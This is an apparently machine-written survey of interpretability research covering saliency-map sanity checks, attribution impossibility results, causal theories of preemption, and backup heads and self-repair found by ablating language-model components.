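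For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The bird in one photograph remained visible in the maps after several rounds of randomisation, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input explains the difference. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is, and even random numbers multiplied by the picture look like the digit. Whether GradCAM passed also depended on the measure. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did.

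A saliency map of an untrained network can outline the edges in an image even when the method computes the gradient correctly. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single 3×3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is too, but both change at an edge. The outline therefore comes from the network's architecture and the image, not from training.

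*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later found the same division on images. Randomizing the weights changed the maps for every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified, including DeepLIFT.

### Objections to the weight test

A saliency map can also look the same for a trained and an untrained network because both respond to the same part of the image. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture. An untrained network may respond mostly to the digit, and the trained network should, so a good attribution method could highlight it for both. Many ImageNet photographs pose a similar problem because they show one centred object that matches the label.

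In causal terms, the task is a confounder. It determines what the trained network learns and also which images the researcher uses in the test. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks $t$ for which the image $x$ could have served:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is the untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues' test is the special case that uses only natural tasks.

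Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which a trained network should rely on something different. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they pasted together two small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one from a fixed group of classes. The guided backpropagation map for this network showed only the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network and for one not trained on this task covered both pictures. The plain gradient behaved the same way. They conclude that the check gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

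Their examples are few, and they judged the maps by eye, though they knew from the design of each task what a correct map should show. Even so, the examples refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. But on an ordinary photograph of one object, someone who sees only the guided backpropagation map still cannot tell a trained network from a random one.

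The similarity measures have a flaw of their own, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, traced to the formula for SSIM. For patches $A$ and $B$ at the same place in two maps, the formula multiplies two factors. The first compares the average values of the patches, and the second is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

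where $c$ is a constant. If a method outputs random noise, the covariance is about 0 and this second factor is close to 0. The two maps count as very different, which is what the test rewards. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

Binder and colleagues also object to randomising from the top. In a network $g(\phi(x))$, $\phi$ is the lower part, which stays intact, and $g$ is the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so a faithful method must score that pixel near 0 both before and after randomisation. When they randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, another image classifier, grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant in the maps. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry values past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer, the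 network's 1,000 logits still correlated with the original ones, and a map shouldn't change much if the network has barely changed.

Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do poorly on the weight test, but in experiments they predicted the effect of blurring image regions better than the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. This is evidence for guided backpropagation only if one already accepts change in the model's output as the standard of importance.

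Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. In the first version, they averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomised from the bottom layer up. Gradient methods then scored worse than before. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so removing the noise closed only about a tenth of the gap.

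The second version does without similarity measures. Hedström and colleagues sort the scores in a map into bins and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after they have randomised the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

with $e$ the original map and $\hat e$ the one for the random network. They expect a faithful method to give a positive $q$, because a random network should yield a more disordered map. Across four combinations of network and dataset, none of ten methods was consistently the best, and none reached the entropy of a fully random map. The histogram has a blind spot, though, since it records how often each score occurs but not where. A map that shifted from one object to another could keep the same entropy and get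 a $q$ of 0.

Researchers still use the original test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it alongside other diagnostics. After the last three layers of VGG-16 were reset, the maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but an SSIM of only about 0.45 to 0.56, so they were almost identical by one measure and clearly different by the other. Even the high correlation does not prove the method unreliable, because most of the network was intact.

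### Adding a constant to the input

The weight test changes the network and checks that the map changes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did the reverse and changed something that makes no difference to the network's decisions. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the biases in the first layer to cancel it, $b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$, so that

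$$w^\top(x + m) + b_2 = w^\top x + b_1$$

The two networks are identical after this point. In the experiment, the first network took black pixels as 0 and white pixels as 1, and the second took black as −1 and white as 0. Both classified the same digits with 98.3% accuracy.

Both networks have the same gradients and the same guided backpropagation maps, but their gradient times input maps differ. If a white pixel and a black pixel each have a gradient of 0.3, their scores are 0.3 and 0 in the first network, and 0 and −0.3 in the second. The first map therefore attributes the output entirely to the strokes of the digit, and the second attributes it entirely to the background.

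Integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks when the baseline was a black image, because the black image shifted together with the data. With a baseline of zeros the maps differed, because zero represents black in one network's inputs and white in the other's. Occlusion with zeros has the same problem. But a black baseline does not protect against other shifts. When Kindermans and colleagues added a picture of checkered boxes to every input, the boxes appeared in the integrated gradients map. They could also choose an added image that made gradient times input produce a drawing of a cat for one particular digit.

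Each integrated gradients map may be right for its own baseline, because changing the baseline changes the comparison, as in Sarpong and Commey's product example. But a user who doesn't know how the data was scaled doesn't know what the baseline depicts. The cat example shows that someone who controls the preprocessing can exploit this.

The results of the two kinds of test do not line up:

| Method | Random weights (map should change) | Constant added to input (map should stay the same) |
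|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Stays the same |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes on standard image tasks | Stays the same |
| Gradient times input | Signs change, visible shape remains | Changes |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, visible shape remains | Depends on the baseline and the constant |

### Scoring the maps

A pass or a fail does not tell a user which of several methods to choose. For that, researchers often delete pixels in the order of their scores and record how fast the output falls, much as Hao did with letters. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ deletions, a common metric is

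$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. The name is short for "area over the perturbation curve". When the highest-scoring pixels go first, a large value is good. When the lowest-scoring pixels go first, a small value is good, since removing unimportant pixels should do little. Another metric, called faithfulness, changes one pixel at a time and correlates the drop in output with the pixel's score.

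Tomsett and colleagues asked whether these metrics agree with each other and whether each gives consistent results. They used one network, trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and compared the gradient, gradient times input, SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's Shapley-value method), deep Taylor decomposition (a method related to LRP), and an edge detector. They left out tests that retrain the network after removing pixels, because those tests cannot score an individual map.

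The ranking of the methods depended on which pixels were replaced first and what colour replaced them. When the highest-scoring pixels were replaced first, gradient times input did best with the average colour and SHAP did best with a random colour. When the lowest-scoring pixels were replaced first, the ranking roughly reversed, and the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best. The edge detector did well despite having no access to the network, because it gives low scores to large uniform areas, and replacing these with the average colour removes little information.

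The metrics also ranked methods inconsistently from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Values under 0.65 usually count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, which tended to get the same rank each time. Faithfulness and the highest-first version of AOPC are both supposed to measure whether a map fits the network, but their correlation was at most 0.34.

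Tomsett and colleagues present this as an illustration from one model, and their averages over 10,000 images were precise. An average can show that one method does better than another on a given metric, but it gives little assurance about the single image that a doctor or an engineer wants explained.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

All of these tests are experiments, so a defender of a method can always blame the model or the metric. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a result that applies to a whole class of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP. It concerns the use of attribution scores to predict what a model would do if one feature changed a little. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the chance of approval, or a hospital whether a watermark on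 an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

The class has two defining properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

With a single baseline input, this is the completeness property of integrated gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues call a method linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, the method gives feature $j$ the same score it would give if $f_j$ were the whole model.

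The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough. For each kind of behaviour near $x$ that the user wants to distinguish, the class must contain models that behave that way near $x$ and consist of two linear pieces everywhere else. ReLU networks of moderate size can satisfy this condition. The baseline must also put some weight outside the neighbourhood of $x$, as a black image does when $x$ is a photograph.

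For example, suppose a model $f$ has one feature with value 1 and baseline 0, and the user cares about feature values between 0.9 and 1.1. Completeness requires the feature's score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. In the following three models, straight lines join the points.

| Near 1 the model is | $f(0)$ | $f(0.9)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(1.1)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
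| Falling | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

All three get a score of 1, so the user cannot work out from the score whether to raise the feature, lower it or leave it alone. Models that behave the same way near 1 can also get different scores. If the rising model keeps its shape near 1 but $f(0)$ is 5, the score becomes −4. With more features, the model can still depend on only one of them, and linearity then reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

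Suppose the user looks at the score and declares the model "falling" with some probability $h$. The rising and falling models have the same score, so $h$ is the same for both. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict over all falling models, which can't exceed $h$. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict over all rising models, which can't exceed $1 - h$. Therefore

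$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

and someone who tosses a coin without looking at the score reaches the same total.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and trained networks could be better behaved than the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is common. For the simple family $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the score differs from that of the slope at $x = 1$ between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried to predict the effect of moving one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random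 guessing on images. The image result is less damaging because the features were single pixels, and few people want to know the effect of slightly brightening one pixel.

The theorem has a limited scope. Most methods describe a linear model correctly, and for a small enough neighbourhood, the gradient detects without error whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Occlusion is generally not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, although in the one-feature example its score is also $f(1) - f(0)$. That score correctly measures the effect of replacing the feature with the baseline, and a user goes wrong only by reading it as the effect of a small change. The theorem is also separate from the one on correlated features in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026).

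Direct queries survive as well. Once the user has stated exactly which change matters, they can make that change and run the model. Suppose the output never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect a response of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues show that testing $n$ random values raises no false alarms and has a sensitivity of

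$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

### Depending on the model and still missing a cause

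An attribution method can fail in two ways. Its output may not depend on what the network has learned, like that of an edge detector. Or the method may depend on the network at every step and still give a low score to an input that affected the decision. The sanity checks can detect only the first fault.

Both faults matter in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues report that Ruishan Liu and colleagues, in a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. A small function shows why this is unsafe. Let $f(a, b) = a + b - 2ab$, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. At $a = b = 1$ with a baseline of 0, adding $a$ first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers the output by 1. The Shapley value of $a$ is the average of these changes, 0, and integrated gradients also gives 0. Yet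 removing $a$ changes the output from 0 to 1. Occlusion detects this effect, but it gives 0 to both inputs of the capped sum.

A method can produce any of these zeros and still pass the weight test. If the weights changed so that either function became $a + b$, the scores would go from 0 to 1, and the method would pass. Occlusion passes almost automatically, because each score is a difference between two outputs of the network. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that a related method, which searches for a mask to cover the important region, also passes. This shows that the masks depend on the classifier's weights, but not whether they cover everything the classifier used.

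Sarpong and Commey therefore call the two checks necessary but not sufficient. Finding a missed cause requires either a network whose mechanism is already known, such as Hao's hand-built ones, or a further intervention on the inputs. The right intervention depends on the function. Removing both inputs exposes the false zero for the capped sum, but not for $a + b - 2ab$, because the output returns to 0. For that function, removing one input exposes it.

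## The case for looking at internal mechanisms

In occlusion, ablation and most of the tests that check them, a researcher changes something and records what happens to the output. Some researchers argue that this can't show how a network reached its decision, because a part of the network can cause an output even if the output would have been the same without that part. Philosophers studied this problem long before it came up in neural networks, and their examples make it easier to see what goes wrong in a network.

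### Causes that make no difference

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, started from the idea that a cause makes a difference to its effect, which is also the idea behind occlusion. If two events both happened, the second depends on the first if it would not have happened without it. Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation, but that an event can also have causes it does not depend on.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) shows why. Two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B holds his fire when he sees A pull the trigger. If A had not fired, B would have shot the dictator, so the death does not depend on A. It does not depend on B either, yet only A killed him. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced.

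Lewis's solution was to look at what happened between A's action and the death. A's bullet would not have been in the air if she had not taken aim. By the time it was in the air, B had already decided not to fire, so without the bullet the dictator would have lived. The death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on A's taking aim. Lewis counts A's action as a cause because this chain connects it to the death, and no such chain connects B to the death.

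The solution fails if the second process keeps running until the first has finished. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. The shattering does not depend on Suzy's rock, even when the rock is in mid-flight, because without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

Joseph Halpern, Judea Pearl and others have since developed a test for what they call actual causation, which gives the expected answer here. It begins by writing the story as equations, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

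$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT\,(1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH)$$

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, but only Suzy's rock hits it. The variables $ST$ and $BT$ represent whether Suzy and Billy throw, $SH$ and $BH$ whether their rocks hit, and $BS$ whether the bottle shatters. To test whether Suzy's throw was a cause, we hold everything off the path from her throw to the bottle at its actual value, which means $BH = 0$, and then set $ST$ to 0. The bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. To test Billy's throw, we hold $SH$ at 1 and set $BT$ to 0. The bottle still shatters, so his throw was not a cause.

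If both rocks hit at the same moment and either would have been enough, the shattering is overdetermined. The capped sum from the first section has this structure. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinion on whether each rock counts as a cause. Freezing the other variables at their actual values does not make the shattering depend on Suzy's throw, since Billy's rock also hit. A weaker version of the test therefore lets the other variables take values they could have had. With $BT$ at 0, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, and with $ST$ at 0 it depends on Billy's. But without some limit on the choice of values, the weaker version also makes Billy a cause in the original story, because the shattering depends on his throw once $SH$ is frozen at 0.

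### How researchers found backup heads

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers inherited both problems when they adopted ablation. All the neurons in a layer act at the same time, and some probably have similar effects. He imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms, another that detects political terms, and a third that receives input from both and predicts the names of countries. If either input alone brings the third neuron close to its maximum activation, ablating just one changes little, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

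Mueller supports this by noting that engineers can often prune a network or train a smaller copy of it without losing much performance. That is evidence of redundancy in general, but he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also concedes that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each has some measurable effect of its own.

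However, researchers had already found preemption. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, predicts the last word of a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measured the model's performance as the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the other name, which averaged 3.56.

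Wang and colleagues began with the heads that affect this difference directly. For each head, they took its output on a matching sentence with three unrelated names and inserted it only along the routes to the logits that bypass all other attention heads. Three heads in the last few layers had a large positive effect. The team called them name mover heads because they attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

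They then ablated all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though it should have collapsed if the model relied on these heads alone to copy the name.

When Wang and colleagues repeated their search in the ablated model, they found other heads that now affected the logits directly. They picked the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name mover heads. Before the ablation, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two copied "John". These heads therefore only loosely resemble the second assassin, since some of them were already doing related work in the intact model.

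Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that the network learns to work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation between layers of Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. Compensation can therefore arise without dropout, though dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

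According to Mueller, a simple ablation finds the component that acts and misses only its backup, but this is true only when the backup makes up for part of the loss. If the backup makes up for all of it, ablating the acting component doesn't change the output, so the ablation misses that component too. Wang and colleagues found the three name mover heads by their direct effect. If they had only ablated the heads and looked at the output, they would have had little reason to think the heads mattered.

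A researcher who checks an explanation by its output alone faces the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit of 26 heads that kept 87% of the original logit difference when they ablated the rest. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads reproduced the model's performance about as well. To tell such circuits apart, they asked whether the circuit $C$ and the whole model $M$ still perform alike after both lose the same set of heads $K$. If $F$ is the average logit difference, the gap

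$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small for every choice of $K$. Suppose a model contains two parallel mechanisms, either of which is enough, and a researcher has found only one. The circuit gives the right output until $K$ contains the whole of that mechanism. Then the circuit has nothing left, while the model still works.

The gap was small for the random sets that Wang and colleagues tried and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would widen it, it rose to as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore still missing something, even though it included the backup heads.

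### Telling redundancy from self-repair

An ablation with no effect can have several explanations, and McGrath and colleagues describe two of them with a single equation. One component produces a number $w$, which in the intact model equals the input $u$. A later component responds to $w$ and $u$ by adding $f(w, u)$, so the output is

$$y = w + f(w, u)$$

Here $f$ is the response of the later component, not the output of the whole model as in earlier formulas. Which responses would leave $y$ unchanged when someone sets $w$ to 0? One possibility is erasure:

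$$f(w, u) = -w$$

The later component cancels whatever the earlier one wrote, so $y$ is 0 with or without the ablation. The other is self-repair:

$$f(w, u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this case, the later component adds nothing in the intact model and supplies the missing $u$ after the ablation, so $y$ equals $u$ with or without the ablation. Chinchilla 7B partially compensates in two ways. After an ablation, a later attention layer may add more to the top token's logit, and late MLP layers that had been lowering this logit lower it less.

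We can see how such cases differ from redundancy by setting $u = 1$, ablating the first component ($w = 0$), and comparing its direct effect, with the other components held fixed, to its total effect, with the others allowed to change. In the table, $b$ is the output of another component, which stays at 1 during the ablation.

| Case | Intact output | Output after ablation, others held | Output after ablation, others free | Direct effect | Total effect |
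|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain contribution, $y = w$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy, $y = \min(1, w + b)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erasure | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Component not used, $y = b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total effect is 0 in every row but the first. The direct effect distinguishes self-repair from redundancy, since it is 1 for self-repair and 0 for redundancy. Self-repair depends on a later component reacting, and holding the other components at their original values prevents that reaction.

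The two effects do not distinguish every mechanism. Self-repair and erasure give the same pair of values, so a researcher has to look at the later component, whose contribution in the intact model is 0 under self-repair and −1 under erasure. Redundancy and a component that the model does not use also give the same pair as each other. A researcher can tell these two cases apart by ablating $b$ first and then $w$, because the second ablation lowers the output only if $b$ and $w$ are redundant.

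The table also applies only to components that can affect the output directly, which a head at an earlier token position can't. If a later head makes up for the loss of such a head, the two effects look like those of redundancy. A researcher can avoid this by measuring the head's effect on the component that reads from it instead of on the logits.

Measuring a component's direct effect resembles the test with Suzy and Billy, but it freezes every other component, whereas the test freezes only those off the chosen path. In the self-repair example, freezing $f$ at its original value of 0 and removing $w$ lowers the output from 1 to 0. By this test, $w$ caused the output, even though removing it without freezing $f$ changed nothing. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact model or the one that compensates after the ablation, and they suggest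 Halpern's work on actual causation for approaching the question. They did not apply the test to Chinchilla. Doing so would require deciding which of the model's many components lie on the path.

### Why dependence need not pass along a chain

Suppose a researcher has shown that the output depends on component B and that B depends on component A. It is tempting to conclude that the output depends on A. Another of Hall's examples shows why this does not follow. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. With $A = 1$ if the boulder falls, $D = 1$ if the hiker ducks and $L = 1$ if the hiker lives,

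$$D = A, \qquad L = 1 - A(1 - D)$$

If the boulder falls and the hiker does not duck, $L$ is 0, so survival depends on ducking. Ducking depends on the boulder. But if the boulder never falls, the hiker does not duck and lives anyway, so survival does not depend on the boulder.

Lewis's theory counts the boulder as a cause of survival, because he defined causation by chains of dependence. He later defended this answer, arguing that people reject it because boulders generally kill hikers. Mueller needs only the narrower claim that dependence does not always pass along a chain. Erasure is an example of this in a network. The output $y$ depends on the later component's response $f$, and $f$ depends on $w$, but setting $w$ to 0 leaves $y$ at 0.

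Mueller cites a result of Halpern's that dependence passes from $A$ through $B$ to $C$ if every path from $A$ to $C$ goes through $B$ and, for each value of $B$, some value of $A$ produces it. The hiker's story fails the first condition because the boulder can also hit the hiker directly. Mueller expects most networks to fail both, since many neurons feed into each neuron and information can take many routes. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer is a suitable bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret easily.

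A circuit map that includes only components whose ablation changes the output can leave out those needed to explain how an important intermediate result arose, but a map of every local dependence quickly becomes too large to read.

Mueller found such an omission in a circuit for Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. Marks and colleagues had traced how this model continues numbered lists, for example by predicting "4" after the first three items. Their circuit consisted of features, which are patterns of internal activity extracted by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Features are easier to interpret than single neurons. One feature in an attention layer made the model more likely to predict the next item in a sequence. The circuit contained nothing that led into this feature, so it did not explain how the model recognised a sequence.

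Mueller then used the same method to explain the activation of the succession feature instead of the difference between two logits. The new circuit contained the missing steps. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, those in the next layer responded to numbers in any order, and those in the layer after that responded to numbers in increasing order. Another set of features progressed from detecting commas in general to detecting commas in lists of numbers. Mueller concluded that the succession feature responds mainly to numbers, although it had seemed to respond to other ordered lists as well.

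Mueller calls the case an anecdote, and he labelled the features by hand. The new circuit also included features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts he used more than how the model counts. The example still shows that a researcher can study a mechanism without giving up interventions, since Mueller kept the method and changed the quantity he measured.

Based on these cases, he advises researchers to read each connection in a circuit as a claim about the two parts it joins, and to keep some components that affect later components but not the output. Using varied texts, and testing on texts that differ from them in controlled ways, should help filter out details such as the citation features. Because nobody can test every combination of components, he suggests a greedy search, which builds a set one component at a time.

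He also recommends both ablating and activating components. A component would count as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour, or if activating it when it is normally inactive produces the behaviour. This rule finds both inputs of the capped sum, which ablating one input at a time would miss, and both inputs of the product $ab$, which activating one input at a time would miss.

The rule has a drawback that Mueller does not discuss. Activating an idle backup component can also produce the behaviour, so the rule would count that component as a cause even of an output to which it contributed nothing. A researcher mapping everything a model could use for a task may want this, but it is wrong as an account of what produced one particular output.

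### Whether a missed part matters

Someone who judges importance by output change can accept all of this and ask why it matters. If removing the name movers lowers performance by only 5%, an engineer who wants a smaller model can do without them, whatever they did in the intact model. Mueller partly agrees, writing that knowing which components directly affect the output may be enough for editing or pruning a model. But he also cites Hase and colleagues, who found that the places where interventions located a fact were not the best places to edit it.

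The reply works when someone has tested the exact change being planned, but it does not extend to combinations of changes. If two components each have a total effect of 0 because either is enough on its own, an engineer can safely remove one but not both. Someone who wanted to stop GPT-2 from completing these sentences correctly would find that ablating the name movers has almost no effect. They would need to know about the backups, even though their only goal is to change the output.

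Another version of the reply is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many components to search. Mueller objects that the misses may not be random. If networks store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, ablation studies will keep missing the same kinds. This is a reasonable worry, but he doesn't identify any kind of information that is missed in this way.

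Knowing a mechanism can also help predict what a model will do with unusual inputs. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small picks the right name partly by detecting which name appears twice. They therefore expected the model to make more mistakes if both names appeared twice, and tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John, the name that was already repeated, the figure was 0.4%, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort, and that they do not fully understand how the model processes them.

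## Does an ablation with no effect show that a component was unused?

An ablation with no effect does not show that a component was unused, because redundancy, self-repair and erasure can each leave the output unchanged. How much this matters depends on how often trained models compensate for ablations, and how fully. Researchers have found compensation in many of the language models they have tested, but it is usually incomplete, and its size varies with the model, the task and even the token.

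### Ablating whole layers

McGrath and colleagues found the problem by comparing two measures of a layer's importance in Chinchilla 7B. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit. The total effect is how much the logit falls when the layer is ablated, which includes any damage to later layers that rely on it. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the logit than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace those it lost.

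To measure the compensation, they used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. They ablated every attention layer and every MLP layer in turn, always at the last token position, and did the following for each ablation:

1. Run the intact model and record each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer.
2. Replace one layer's output with its output on another prompt, let the later layers respond, and record their direct effects again.
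3. Add up the changes in the later layers' direct effects. This sum is the compensation.

If the ablated layer's direct effect is $D$ and later layers compensate by $C$, the total effect is roughly $D - C$. For each layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting $C$ from $D$ across the prompts. The fit was closest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. This measures how predictable the compensation was, not how large it was. For ablations in the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that adds 2 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

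When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less. Other attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network. The best-known number for the Hydra effect therefore mostly measures MLP layers lowering the logit less, and only to a small extent one attention layer taking over from another.

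The linear relation held only in the middle layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act through later layers. The last layers have few layers after them that could compensate.

Compensation changes the ranking of components in an ablation study only if it restores a larger share of the loss for some components than for others. If it always restored 70%, every score would shrink by 70% but the ranking would stay the same, so compensation would do little harm.

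### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated one attention head at a time on general text, because ablating a whole layer is a drastic change and short factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. They measured how resample ablation changed the logit of the correct next token in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens from The Pile, the model's training data. They repeated the measurement on models of other sizes and families.

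Their measure of self-repair is the part of the direct effect that does not show up in the total effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The direct effect is 0.5 and the total effect is 0.2, so the self-repair is 0.3. Ablation would therefore understate the head's direct effect by more than half. This calculation assumes that the replacement output adds nothing to the correct token's logit, which is roughly true because the replacement comes from unrelated text.

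Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. On those tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family they tested. The repair was usually partial, so ablating the head still lowered the logit a little. Some of the repair, perhaps 30%, came from the final rescaling of the residual stream and not from any head or neuron.

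Another part of the self-repair came from a mechanism called anti-erasure. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, which leaves 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3 rather than 1. The self-repair is therefore 0.7, although no component has taken over the head's function.

A few neurons often do much of this repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a late layer and looked at the last MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons. In over 40% of cases, the neuron that repaired the most restored 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens, so a researcher can't identify the repairing neurons once and hold them fixed in every later experiment.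 Many other neurons also changed slightly in both directions, and Rushing and Nanda suspect these changes largely cancel out.

The amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. One head in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects that hardly predicted the effect of ablating it. On some tokens the repair was larger than the loss, and the model did better without the head. An average total effect of zero can therefore hide large effects on individual tokens. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit on two tokens, and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.3 on one and raises it by 0.3 on the other, the average effect of ablation is 0.

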